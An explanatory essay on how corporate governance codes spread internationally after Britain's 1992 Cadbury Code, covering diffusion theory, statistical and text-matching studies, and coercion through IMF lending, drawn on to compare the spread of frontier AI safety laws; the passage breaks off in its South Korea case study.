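# How AI safety rules spread between jurisdictions: lessons from corporate governance codes

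## The Cadbury Code and how rules pass between countries

AI safety rules are laws, codes and public commitments under which developers of the most capable AI models assess and try to limit the severe risks of those models. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and three US states have adopted such rules, and parts of them are very similar. Legislators in one jurisdiction (a country, state or bloc that makes its own law) may have borrowed from another, a stronger party may have pressed several jurisdictions to adopt similar rules, or each may have reached them separately in response to the same worry. A handful of cases over two years provides little evidence for telling these explanations apart.

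Company law offers a longer record of rules spreading between countries than AI safety does. A corporate governance code is a set of recommended practices for the boards of companies listed on a stock exchange, and it is usually not legally binding. In December 1992 a British committee published the Cadbury Code, and later codes elsewhere took up many of its ideas. Cuomo, Mallin and Zattoni report in *Corporate governance codes* that 91 countries had issued a code by the end of 2014. Researchers have since had time to study which countries followed which, and why.

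### Why Britain wrote a code

The 1992 report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance is known as the Cadbury Report after the committee's chairman, the industrialist Adrian Cadbury. The London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council, which oversaw British accounting standards, set up the committee in May 1991 because they feared that investors no longer trusted company accounts or auditors. Coloroll, a wallpaper group, and Polly Peck, the conglomerate of the businessman Asil Nadir, had both collapsed without any sign of trouble in their published accounts, according to *Access the report*, Cambridge Judge Business School's short history of the committee. The committee pointed to loose accounting standards, the lack of a clear framework for directors to review their own controls, and commercial pressure that made it hard for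 auditors to stand up to demanding boards.

People now tend to connect the code with two larger scandals, the share-trading fraud at the brewer Guinness and the collapse of Robert Maxwell's media empire. *Diffusion of regulatory innovations* (Gerner-Beuerle, 2016) names both as background. The Guinness fraud came well before the committee. Maxwell's frauds came to light only after the committee had started work, when investigators found after his death that he had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in the same period, amid revelations of widespread crime. These later scandals explain why the committee's report mattered so much, but not why the committee existed. Many in business feared that Parliament would impose boardroom rules by statute, and Cadbury wrote in his preface that the committee had drawn far more attention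 than he had envisaged.

Businesses did not welcome the first draft, published in May 1992. Peter Morgan, head of the Institute of Directors, called it "divisive", objecting mainly to language that seemed to split the board into executives and their overseers. The committee received more than 200 written responses, most of them broadly favourable, and toned down several proposals before publishing the final text that December.

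### What the committee recommended

The code itself takes up three pages at the back of the report. It is written for the British single board, where executive directors, who manage the company day to day, sit with part-time non-executive directors from outside the company. Most of the code is meant to give the non-executive directors real influence.

The committee held that the chairman, who runs the board, should "in principle" be a different person from the chief executive, who runs the company. The code is less strict. It calls for a clear division of responsibilities, so that no one individual has unfettered power, and allows one person to hold both posts if the board has a strong independent element with a recognised senior member.

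The Cadbury Committee recommended that every board have at least three non-executive directors, two of them independent. It defined directors as independent if, apart from their fees and shareholdings, they had no business or other relationship with the company that could materially interfere with their judgement. Each board decided which directors met this definition. The committee asked only that most of the non-executives be independent, but popular summaries often overstate this. Cambridge Judge Business School, for example, says the committee asked for a majority of outsiders on the whole board. A board of nine executives and three non-executives could have met the numerical test, although the committee also wanted the non-executives to be numerous and able enough for their views to carry weight.

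The third group of recommendations covers board committees, which handle matters where managers' interests may differ from the company's. All listed companies should have an audit committee of at least three non-executives to deal with the external auditor. A remuneration committee, made up wholly or mainly of non-executives, should make recommendations on executive pay. The report also describes a nomination committee, which proposes new directors, as good practice.

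Little of this was new. The committee described the code as a reflection of existing best practice in Britain, where around two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies already had audit committees. It also looked to the United States, where the New York Stock Exchange had required audit committees since 1978 and where, in 1987, the Treadway Commission, an inquiry into company reporting, had judged them critical to honest accounts. One of the code's main recommendations was therefore already in use in the United States, although histories of how governance rules spread usually start with the Cadbury Code.

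### Comply or explain

The committee chose not to make the code binding, but it wanted the stock exchange to enforce a duty to disclose. Under comply or explain, a listed company states publicly whether it follows the code and gives its reasons for each provision it does not follow. Shareholders who find the reasons unsatisfactory can press the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. The London Stock Exchange agreed to make the statement a condition of listing, and the committee asked for the first statements in reports for financial years ending after 30 June 1993. A company could depart from the code without breaking any rule if it explained why, but the exchange could publicly censure a company that did not disclose a departure. *Cadbury report*, a guide from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, says the code is widely seen as the first of the comply-or-explain type.

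The Cadbury committee gave two reasons for preferring a voluntary code to a statute. Companies differ, and a small one may have good reason to depart from a provision that suits a large one. A statute would also set a minimum, and boards might then comply with its letter and ignore its spirit. But the committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back its recommendations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the early support for the code came from agreement with its contents and how much from fear of legislation.

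The arrangement depends heavily on investors. By 1992 pension funds, insurers and other institutions owned most of the shares in quoted British companies, and the committee looked to them to insist on compliance. The compliance statement would give them an agenda for their talks with boards. Nobody else would judge whether an explanation was good, and auditors would review only the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively. If shareholders do not read the explanations, or do not care, little remains of the mechanism except the publicity, and researchers disagree about how well it works.

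Other countries adopted the idea, but not all of them made the statement compulsory. Cuomo and colleagues distinguish countries where the listing authority requires the statement, such as Singapore and Australia, from countries where the law does, such as Germany and the Netherlands. In a third group, including Lebanon and Tunisia, disclosure is voluntary. An investor there who finds no statement cannot tell whether the company ignores the recommended practices or follows them without mentioning it.

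### Coercion, emulation and competition

Social scientists use the word diffusion for the process by which one jurisdiction's adoption of a rule makes adoption elsewhere more likely. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in the *Introduction* to a set of studies on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, write that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically condition a government's own decisions. Evidence of diffusion therefore has to rule out the possibility that governments decided independently. Ten countries may adopt the same policy within five years because the same shock hit all of them, which would not be diffusion. Diffusion can produce similar policies, but similarity does not prove diffusion. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, notes that many empirical researchers treated similarity as the cause of diffusion rather than a result.

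Two lists of mechanisms dominate the literature. The older one, in DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), names three kinds of pressure that make organisations grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because organisations that do not know what works copy those that seem to. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring similar ideas of proper practice to every organisation that employs them.

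Simmons and colleagues list four ways policies spread between states: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *Transnational diffusion*, a later review of the field, lists the same four.

Coercion, in their account, depends on unequal power. A strong government, acting directly or through an international body, changes a weaker government's incentives so that it adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. The stronger government may threaten force, attach conditions to loans and trade, or control expertise. In softer forms of coercion, the pressure may be unintended. A large country may adopt a rule for its own purposes and leave its neighbours little choice but to follow, as in one reading of Mexico's liberalisation after the United States and Canada agreed on free trade. To show that coercion took place, a researcher has to identify the party applying the pressure and show that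 it favoured the policy and that the adopters depended on it.

Competition spreads policies between countries that are equals. Suppose that several countries regulate business heavily. As long as all of them do, an investor gains little by moving from one to another. Then one government loosens its rules, and the others loosen theirs because they fear that capital and jobs will go there. This fear is enough to spread the policy even if investors are wrong about its merits. The mechanism does require that the policy matter to investors or buyers fairly soon, and that governments know who their rivals are. Simmons and colleagues describe it mainly as a force for lighter regulation, because liberalisation was their subject. Competition can also tighten rules when investors or customers prefer strict ones, as may well happen with a governance code that promises outside shareholders better protection.

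Emulation means adopting a policy because others have made it look proper or modern, whether or not anyone can show that it works. Experts may advocate the policy, a powerful country may serve as the example, or a government may follow countries with which it shares a language, religion or history. Learning occurs when evidence from elsewhere changes a government's beliefs about what a policy does, and the sign of it is that adoption follows measurable success. In practice the two overlap, since no government can examine all the evidence and most look to the countries they already watch.

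The sociologists' and political scientists' lists partly overlap. Both include coercion, and the sociologists' mimetic and normative pressures together roughly correspond to emulation among states. The older, sociological list omits competition because DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the force making bureaucracies alike. That list also has no clear counterpart to learning.

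| Term used below | Among organisations | Among states | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Coercive pressure | Coercion | A stronger party wanted the rule, and adopters depended on that party |
| Emulation | Mimetic and normative pressure | Emulation | Adopters share experts, language or a peer group with earlier adopters, whatever the rule's results |
| Competition | None | Competition | Adopters follow their rivals for investment, firms or market share |
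| Learning | None | Learning | Adoption follows measured success elsewhere |

The first three channels matter most for AI safety rules. Learning matters less because most of these rules are so recent that there are few results to learn from, and copying a new rule in the hope that it will work is closer to emulation.

Actual cases often fit more than one of these terms. When the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan, that is coercion, but the borrower's officials may also believe what the Fund's economists tell them. A government that issues a governance code to reassure foreign investors might be competing or emulating, and a useful clue is whether it watches its direct rivals or the countries it admires. Similar terms are also used for the pressure a code puts on companies within a country, which is a separate question from why the country has a code. Cuomo and colleagues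 report a classification in which a code exerts coercive pressure if a stock exchange or investors issued it, mimetic pressure if a managers' association did, and normative pressure if anyone else did.

### Legal transplants and decoupling

Lawyers have argued more about what happens to a rule after another country adopts it than about why it spreads. A legal transplant is a rule taken from one legal system and enacted in another. The legal historian Alan Watson popularized the term with his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*, which argued that law usually changes through borrowing and that a rule can do well far from the society that produced it. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 that transplants are impossible because a rule consists of both its words and the meaning that a particular legal culture gives them. In his view, a country can copy the words but not the meaning,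 so the rule it ends up with is different despite having the same wording.

Part of this disagreement is over the definition of a rule. Transplants are everywhere if a rule is just a text, but there may be none if a rule is a text as its users understand it. The rest is empirical, and the Cadbury Code illustrates it well. An independent director is clearly useful in a company with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom can watch the managers. Where one family owns most of the shares, the family can control the managers without help, and the greater danger is that it enriches itself at the expense of the other shareholders. Companies in some countries also have two boards, one to manage and one to supervise, while British companies have a single board. Gerner-Beuerle asks why policymakers in such countries should adopt provisions so similar to the British ones, and warns that rules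 copied merely because they are considered international best practice may be irrelevant at best and costly at worst.

Decoupling is a different kind of failure, in which a rule or policy is formally adopted but practice stays largely unchanged. The idea comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, whose *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) set out to explain why organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures that bear little relation to their daily work. The paper argues that society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a well-run organisation, and an organisation that lacks them loses legitimacy, and with it support and resources. But these structures are general, while the work is specific and often conflicts with them. Strictly enforcing the formal rules would expose the conflict, so the organisation keeps the structure for show, leaves people to sort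 out the work informally, and discourages close inspection.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find it hard to appraise what an organisation produces. A school has more room for it than a factory whose output anyone can count. They did not regard it as fraud, since staff may act in good faith and make things work behind the formal structure, and they took no position on whether the result is bad for society overall. The committee behind the Cadbury Code similarly noticed that American companies had sometimes set up audit committees mainly to satisfy the listing rule, and that these committees had then proved useful.

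A company has decoupled if it reports full compliance but its independent directors never question anything. This is easy to confuse with open non-compliance, such as keeping one person as chairman and chief executive and explaining why, which comply or explain permits. Governments also decouple. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on international treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The poorer countries lacked the money to carry the treaties out, so decoupling need not involve bad faith.

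### What counts as an AI safety rule

The AI rules comparable to governance codes apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Four practices are common in these rules. The developer writes a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe harms its models might cause and how it will assess and limit them. It publishes the framework, often with commercially sensitive passages removed. It evaluates its models by testing them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It reports serious incidents to the authorities.

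Some of these parts are more common than others. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of an EU code, a set of company commitments and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Many, but not all, include incident reporting. The deadline is 72 hours in New York, while in California and the EU it depends on how severe the incident is. The texts differ more over which harms they cover. Current US bills define catastrophe by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and a billion dollars of damage, whereas the EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

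The main instruments, with their dates, are these:

- Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: May 2024, signed by 20 AI companies.
- EU AI Act: June 2024, followed in July 2025 by its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and on which others build systems.
- South Korea's AI Framework Act: passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026.
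- California's S.B. 53: signed in September 2025.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act: signed in December 2025.
- Illinois S.B. 315: approved by June 2026.

The Seoul commitments are soft law, which no court or regulator can enforce, while the statutes are binding. The EU's Code of Practice sits between the two, much as the Cadbury Code did. Companies need not sign it, but those that don't must show by some other adequate means that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. California and New York come close to comply or explain on one point. According to CSIS, both let developers decide whether to use outside auditors and require them only to disclose whether they did, while Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory. None of these rules has the audience that the British design relied on, shareholders who can vote against a company's directors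 if they dislike its explanation. Most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such vote, so the judging falls to regulators or to anyone who reads the published framework.

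## What statistics show about the spread of governance codes

Governance codes spread slowly for several years after the Cadbury Code and then quickly. Cuomo and colleagues found nine countries with a code by 1997 and 43 by 2002. The pace picked up after 1999, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Corporate Governance Network, an association of investors, published their own principles. The number of new and revised codes peaked in 2002, just after the frauds at the American companies Enron and WorldCom, and again in 2009 and 2010, after the financial crisis. European countries issued 174 of the 345 national codes published by the end of 2014.

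When the spread began depends on what counts as a code. *Codes of Good Governance* (Aguilera and Cuervo-Cazurra, 2009) lists the United States first, in 1978, and Hong Kong second, in 1989. Whatever the starting point, the dates alone cannot show whether countries copied one another or reacted to the same scandals. Most statistical studies have examined only whether and when a country issued a code. Gerner-Beuerle traced individual rules from code to code, so his study is the most useful for seeing how diffusion works and how far statistics can establish it.

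### Scoring 106 codes

He collected all 106 governance codes that 23 European countries issued from 1992 to 2012. He chose countries with at least two codes available in English. These countries account for 98 percent of the stock market value of the European Economic Area and Switzerland. France has two bodies that write codes, one for employers and one for fund managers, so he followed 24 code issuers.

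He looked only at rules on the make-up of boards. If a country's statutes already contain a rule, its absence from the code tells a researcher nothing, and statutes rarely go into details such as how many directors must be independent. In their strictest form, the six rules are:

- At least half of the board are non-executive directors.
- Most of the non-executive directors are independent.
- The code defines independence by a list of criteria, such as not having worked for the company in recent years.
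- The chairman and the chief executive are different people.
- A chief executive who steps down waits at least three years before becoming chairman.
- The board has nomination, audit and remuneration committees, each with a majority of independent non-executives.

For countries where companies have two boards, such as Germany, he left out the rules on the share of non-executives and on separating the posts of chair and chief executive, because the two-board structure already guarantees both.

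Each rule in each code received a score from 0 to 1, in two steps. The first step used a fixed scale, with 0 for no meaningful provision, 1 for the strictest version in practical use and, for most rules, 0.5 for a weaker version. The second step lowered the score, usually by a quarter or a half, if the provision was optional, allowed exceptions or was too vague to give a clear instruction.

His own example is the rule on chairman and chief executive. The British code of 2012 provides that the two roles "should not be exercised by the same individual". It contains no exception, so it scores 1. Under the Italian code of 2011 it is "appropriate" to avoid concentrating offices in one person, though according to the commentary, combining them can suit smaller companies. An Italian company may combine the roles and still comply fully with the code, but its board must give its reasons in the annual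 governance report and appoint a lead independent director as a counterweight. Because of these safeguards, he took off only a quarter, and Italy scores 0.75. He took off half for a Greek code of 1999, under which companies "should be encouraged" to separate the posts, so it scores 0.5.

An issuer counts as having adopted a rule once its code scores 0.75 or more. Italy, Cyprus and the French fund managers' association all score exactly 0.75 on this rule. If he had treated the Italian provision like the Greek one, Italy would never have counted as an adopter. He explains every such adjustment in a published protocol, so other researchers can check them, but with only 13 adopters of this rule, a few judgement calls can make some difference to the results.

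The Cadbury Code averages only 0.27 on this scale and meets just one of the six rules, the one requiring a majority of independent directors among the non-executives. It scores 0 on separating the chairman from the chief executive because it allowed one person to hold both posts. British codes from 2003 onwards average 0.92. Britain was the first country to reach the 0.75 threshold on independent directors, on the definition of independence and on separating the top posts. Belgium and Spain required half the board to be non-executive in 1998, five years before Britain did, and Cyprus, France, Slovakia and Switzerland were a year ahead of Britain on committees. Much of what spread across Europe was therefore a set of rules that several countries had tightened in turn, and Britain was most often the first to do so.

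### A model of how soon issuers adopt

To test whether earlier adoptions made later ones more likely, he used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until something happens. For each rule the model is:

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β₁D + β₂D² + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ)

- **h_i(t)** is the hazard, meaning the rate at which issuer i adopts the rule at time t if it has not done so already.
- **h_0(t)** is the baseline hazard, the rate for an issuer for which D and all the x's are zero. The method leaves its shape open, so committees may be readier to act at some stages of their existence than at others.
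- **D** is the number of codes already in force that contain the rule. He counted them in the year when the committee was probably drafting.
- **D²** lets the effect of one more adopter change as adopters accumulate.
- **x₁ to xₖ** are other features of the country: the share of the stock market that foreign investors hold, the share that domestic institutions hold, whether large shareholders dominate, and its family of legal systems.
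- **β₁, β₂ and the γ's** are the coefficients that the data determine.

An issuer drops out of the calculation once it adopts the rule. Issuers that had not adopted it by the end of 2012 stay in the calculation as non-adopters up to that date.

The squared term reflects an expectation that the first few foreign examples may make a committee consider a rule it had ignored. After six or seven countries have adopted the rule, the committee has probably heard of it and turned it down, so an eighth example is less likely to change its mind. Gerner-Beuerle found this pattern for four of the rules. For the definition of independence, he found instead that the influence of other codes faded as a committee grew older. He did not model the waiting period for chief executives because only three issuers had adopted it in its stricter form.

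The rule on chairman and chief executive shows how the numbers work. He reports the coefficients as ratios, that is, as exp(β). With ownership taken into account, exp(β₁) is 3.339 and exp(β₂) is 0.916. When the number of earlier adopters rises from D to D + 1, D² rises by 2D + 1. One more adopter therefore multiplies the adoption rate by 3.339 × 0.916^(2D + 1), which gives:

| Codes that already have the rule | Effect of one more on the adoption rate |
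|---|---|
| 0 | × 3.06 |
| 2 | × 2.15 |
| 4 | × 1.52 |
| 6 | × 1.07 |
| 10 | × 0.53 |

The first adopter roughly triples the rate at which others follow. By the time six codes contain the rule, a seventh makes almost no difference. After that, further adoptions slow the rest down in the formula, and an eleventh halves the rate. Gerner-Beuerle describes this as a diminishing effect, but the estimates for late adoptions are not very reliable, since any formula with a negative squared term eventually turns downward. The decline probably reflects which issuers are left, because after ten adoptions the holdouts are mostly countries with a settled objection. His coefficients also put the turning point at six to eight adopters for the rules on independent directors and on committees.

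This also affects how to read his main result, that each additional code with a given rule raises the odds of adoption by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Those factors are exp(β₁) alone, so they come close to the effect of the first adopter but greatly overstate the effect of the fifth or sixth. They are also ratios of rates, not of odds.

### What predicted adoption

The next table gives the results for the five rules he modelled. The last two columns show ratios from the versions of the model that include ownership. A ratio above 1 means faster adoption, and a ratio below 1 means slower adoption.

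| Rule | First adopted | Issuers that adopted by 2012 | Earlier adopters, exp(β₁) | Concentrated ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of board non-executive | 1998 | 10 | 2.06 (not significant) | 0.13 |
| Most non-executives independent | 1992 | 15 | 3.40 | 0.26 |
| Detailed definition of independence | 2003 | 9 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Chairman and chief executive separate | 1998 | 13 | 3.34 | 0.32 |
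| Three board committees | 2002 | 17 | 1.81 | 0.37 |

The number of earlier adopters was the strongest predictor. It was statistically significant for every rule except the one on non-executive directors, though only at the 10 percent level for the definition of independence. He suggests that countries adopted the rule on non-executive directors in quick succession because it was the least controversial of the board rules.

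Concentrated ownership had the opposite effect. He classed a country as concentrated if the largest shareholder or bloc in its median listed company controlled at least 44 percent of the votes. When he considered ownership alone, these countries adopted the rule on non-executive directors and the definition of independence at about a quarter of the rate elsewhere. When he also allowed for earlier adopters, the rate was between a tenth and an eighth of that elsewhere. His model implies that, where shareholders are dispersed, about 44 percent of issuers include the rule on a majority of independent directors in their first code, and about 79 percent have it by the end of the period. Where ownership is concentrated, it implies that about two-thirds never adopt the rule.

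Contrary to expectation, neither the share of the market held by foreign investors nor the share held by domestic institutions had a significant positive effect on the adoption of any rule. Countries in the French or German legal family adopted the rule on independent directors much more slowly than common-law countries such as Britain, but legal family otherwise made little consistent difference. The estimates are rough because each rests on between nine and 17 adoptions, so the direction of the main findings is more reliable than their size. In one version, the ratio for domestic institutions is 207, yet it is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

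About two-thirds of the countries adopted the rules on non-executive directors, separate top posts and committees. The rule on independence met more resistance. Fifteen years after the Cadbury Code asked for a majority of non-executives to be independent, fewer than half of the other issuers had done the same. The influential French report of 1995 and Spanish report of 1998 were sceptical, because companies there had little experience of independent directors and usually had large shareholders. Part of the delay comes from how it was measured, though. It is counted from 1992, while the average issuer published its first code of any kind nine years later.

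The rate at which committees adopted the independent-majority rule also varied with the committee's age. It was fairly high at the start, when a new committee surveys foreign codes, and dipped while committees waited to revise their first text. It peaked in years six and seven and then fell steadily, so a committee that had passed over the rule in its first few revisions became less and less likely to adopt it.

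Gerner-Beuerle ran a second set of models on amendments, counting any change that brought a code closer to the strictest version. Each additional foreign code with the strict rule multiplied the odds of such a change by 1.2 to 2.2, and the effect again diminished as the number of those codes grew. Changes in the other direction were too rare to model. Issuers most often relaxed the rule on board committees, and he found only seven cases of that in two decades.

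### Imitation or a common cause

In the late 1880s the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of customs across many societies. Some of the societies might have copied one another, he pointed out, so the comparison had fewer independent cases than it seemed to have. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. Copying also distorts the results when researchers study whether a country's ownership or law causes it to adopt a rule. Gerner-Beuerle measured the copying itself by including the number of earlier adopters in his model.

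This does not fully solve the problem. In any given year, nearly every issuer still without the rule faces the same number of earlier adopters, and that number only rises over time, apart from the few cases where an issuer relaxed its code. The model in effect compares committees of the same age that were founded at different dates. The later committees had more foreign examples in front of them, but they also lived through Enron, the growth of international share ownership and a 2005 European Commission recommendation on board structure. Anything that pushed issuers towards stricter rules over those years would look, in the statistics, like the influence of earlier adopters.

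The size of the estimates is a reason to take this concern seriously. Multiplying the steps in the worked example implies that an issuer facing seven codes with separate top posts adopts the rule at about 60 times the rate of an issuer facing none. It is hard to believe that the example set by other codes has so large an effect on its own. Gerner-Beuerle added controls for the periods before and after the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Commission's recommendation, and he reports that his results held. But these controls divide two decades into only three periods, so they cannot pick up a steady trend.

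He offers two interpretations. He leans towards the first, that committees adopt international benchmarks because other countries have accepted them, and use the code as a signal of quality whether or not the rule suits local companies. The second is that the rule repairs a weakness in the country's law that his broad legal families do not capture. In this case, more committees realise that the rule would help them as it spreads and people discuss it more. Earlier adopters still matter because they draw attention to the rule, but the committee judges it on its merits. He accepts that committees might act on either motive or both, and that separating them would take a detailed comparison of each rule with the law around it.

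The findings on ownership are also ambiguous. Small shareholders most need independent directors where a dominant owner might exploit them, yet the countries where such owners are common were the least likely to ask for independent directors. Controlling families and their allies may have had the influence to keep the rule out, or these countries may protect small shareholders by other means, such as voting rights in company law. Gerner-Beuerle leaves the question open. *Determinants of corporate governance codes*, a companion study of 52 codes by the same author, gives some reason to doubt the lobbying explanation. It reports strong evidence that drafters copied international models and no evidence that interest groups succeeded in changing the rules.

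### Efficiency or legitimacy

Management scholars had already asked the same question in different terms. The efficiency explanation is that a country issues a code to fix weaknesses in how its companies answer to shareholders. The legitimacy explanation is that it issues one to make its companies look respectable to outsiders, above all foreign investors. Legitimacy roughly corresponds to emulation, while efficiency covers both countries that reached a rule independently and countries that learned from others' results.

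Aguilera and Cuervo-Cazurra (2004), in *Codes of Good Governance Worldwide*, tested both accounts on 49 countries. They measured the need for efficiency by how well the law protected shareholders, and the pressure for legitimacy by economic openness, government liberalisation and the presence of foreign institutional investors. They concluded that both mattered. But countries with strong legal protection for shareholders were more likely to develop codes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if codes mainly made up for weak law.

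Summaries of this study conflict. An abstract of *Codes of Good Governance Worldwide* in the EconBiz library catalogue describes codes as compensating for deficiencies in shareholder law, and reports no significant effect of openness. Later writers also report the result differently. Gerner-Beuerle cites the two scholars for the view that codes make up for poor investor protection in civil-law countries, while Cuomo and colleagues report a positive link between investor protection and codes. *The Worldwide Diffusion of Codes of Good Governance* (2004), a related study of 35 countries, found that the first code came sooner in countries with more foreign investment and in common-law countries, and that exposure to foreign trade made no difference.

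Gerner-Beuerle objects that foreign investment cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations. Foreign investors may make a country want to look respectable, but they also change who owns its companies, and a country with many outside shareholders may need different rules. He therefore preferred to count earlier adopters, although that measure has the weakness of rising over time.

Unlike the older studies, he found that foreign investors did not matter. His sample covers only Europe, and he explains whether a code contains a strict rule, whereas the older studies explain whether a country has a code at all. Foreign investors may prompt a country to issue a code while domestic owners decide how demanding it is. His scores for the OECD's principles fit this explanation. They average 0.03 for the 1999 version and 0.11 for the 2004 version, because the text was too general to count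 as a strict rule on almost anything. The OECD may have helped to persuade governments that they needed a code, as may lenders, whose loan conditions prompted some codes, but strict wording on boards had to come from other countries.

The content of the codes partly supports the legitimacy explanation. Zattoni and Cuomo (2008), in *Why adopt codes of good governance?*, compared codes from 60 countries and found that civil-law countries wrote less strict recommendations than common-law countries did. Investors in civil-law countries had weaker rights to begin with, so a country trying to repair its system would have had reason to write stricter ones. But civil-law countries were more inclined to extend their codes to unlisted companies, which does little to impress foreign investors. Zattoni and Cuomo attribute the main differences in what codes cover to each country's governance system and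 law. In Gerner-Beuerle's European data, the gap between the legal traditions largely disappears, except on independent directors.

Haxhi and van Ees (2010), in *Explaining diversity in the worldwide diffusion of codes of good governance*, found that among 67 countries, those with more individualist cultures issued more codes. Where people readily accept unequal power, the first code was more likely to come from the government or a directors' or professional association. Elsewhere it was more likely to come from a stock exchange or investors. These effects held after allowing for legal systems and economic institutions. The study explains how many codes countries issued and who issued the first one, so it does not settle why particular rules spread. It does suggest that a variable missing from one model may explain part of the result in another.

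The motive for adopting a practice may also change as it spreads. Enrione, Mazza and Zerboni (2006), in *Institutionalizing codes of governance*, studied 150 codes from 78 countries and described how, after a shock such as a scandal, people work out a general remedy, the remedy spreads, and it finally becomes part of a new institutional order. A country that adopts a code soon after its own scandal is probably trying to fix a problem, while one that adopts a code after most of its neighbours is more likely trying not to be left out. A single coefficient for all countries and years averages over both motives.

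### Copied wording in stewardship codes

Comparing the wording of codes can get around part of Galton's problem. Two committees might each decide that boards need independent directors, but they are unlikely to use the same 30 words. *The Global Diffusion of Stewardship Codes* (Katelouzou and Siems, 2020) uses this approach to study stewardship codes, which are newer than governance codes and set out how pension funds, insurers and asset managers should watch over the companies whose shares they own. These are the same investors on whom comply or explain depends. Britain adopted the first full stewardship code in 2010, after the financial crisis, and revised it in 2012. Eight countries followed with codes or preliminary versions by 2015, and eleven more in 2016 and 2017.

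Katelouzou and Siems ran the English texts of 41 codes and earlier statements, dated from 1991 to 2019, through plagiarism-detection software. It counted the words that each pair of texts shared in identical strings of four or more words. Of the ten most similar pairs by different issuers, five had a British text as the older one. The British code of 2012 and the Malaysian code of 2014 share 501 words in such strings, about 17 percent of each code. One long passage, evidently copied, encourages signatories to review their policy statements every year and to include the contact details of an individual.

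They also found that some codes borrowed from sources other than Britain. The Italian code drew on the code of a European fund managers' association, which shares 561 words with a 2009 British text. The Malaysian and Kenyan codes resemble the International Corporate Governance Network's. Ten codes refer to foreign ones, but only the Italian and Thai codes openly derive from another text, so a researcher who relied on acknowledgements would miss most of the borrowing.

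One limit of the method is that short identical strings can be accidental. Raising the minimum from four words to six cut the overlap between the Korean and Japanese codes from 261 words to 36, while the overlap between the British pairs stayed high. Translation can also hide copying. Codes from Brazil, Taiwan and the Netherlands appear unconnected to the rest, perhaps only because their English translations use a different style. Even where identical wording proves contact, it doesn't show the motive. A committee may copy a sentence because it has studied the rule and agrees with it, or because it needs to produce a code quickly.

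To see which principles had spread, Katelouzou and Siems then picked one marker word for each of the seven principles in the British code of 2012 and counted how often it appeared in the other codes. Conflicts of interest, monitoring of companies and voting had spread almost everywhere. The two principles that had spread least were escalation, which means stepping up the pressure on a company that ignores investors' concerns, and collective action with other investors. Seventeen of the 41 codes never use "escalate" or related words, and 18 never use "collective" or related words.

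Some of these codes are older than the British text of 2012, so they could not have borrowed from it. When the two authors compared only later codes, the evidence on escalation was mixed, and collective action remained the principle with the least British influence. They connect this to ownership. In Hong Kong and Malaysia, families or the state control most public companies, and in Japan shareholders may be reluctant to confront managers. For example, the Malaysian code is the second closest of the 22 later codes to the British code in wording, but only the fifteenth closest in principles, because it leaves out escalation and collective action.

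This resembles what Gerner-Beuerle found for independent directors. In both cases, countries with controlling owners tended to leave out the provisions most likely to trouble those owners, and AI safety rules may lose their most demanding parts in a similar way. The word counts are limited evidence, however. Codes available only in English use "escalate" more often than codes that also exist in another language, so translators may be avoiding an awkward word. Some codes recommend "collaborative" rather than "collective" engagement, which the count misses. Katelouzou and Siems had only 21 codes to compare when they tested for reasons behind the differences, and they make no claim about causes. The clearest difference they found was that codes from public bodies were closer to the British model than codes from private associations. Neither legal family nor the presence of a major financial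 centre made a significant difference.

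## Adoption under pressure from lenders, markets and stronger states

A model that counts earlier adopters cannot show whether a country adopted a code because a committee admired it or because the government needed a foreign loan. Case histories are better for this because coercion follows a recognisable sequence. One party sets a condition on something another needs, such as money, access to a market or membership of a union of states. The other then enacts a rule that it would otherwise have refused or delayed. Eventually the pressure ends, because the borrower repays or the applicant is admitted, and the rule either persists or falls out of use. This last stage is the most informative because it shows whether anyone in the receiving country wanted the rule for its own sake.

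### South Korea and the IMF

In late 1997 South Korea was running out of foreign currency. Foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans to Korean banks, and several of the family-controlled conglomerates known as chaebol had already failed. On 3 December the government signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. The IMF committed about $21 billion, as part of a package of about $58 billion that included money from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and individual governments. A presidential election was two weeks away, so the IMF asked the leading candidates to promise to honour the terms.

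Most of the terms concerned interest rates, the budget and failing banks, but a few dealt with how companies were run. The government agreed to enforce stricter accounting standards, with independent audits and consolidated accounts for whole conglomerates, and to limit the guarantees that companies in a group gave for one another's debts. It also let foreigners own a larger share of listed companies. The World Bank's adjustment loans of 1998 added conditions on company boards and the rights of small shareholders.

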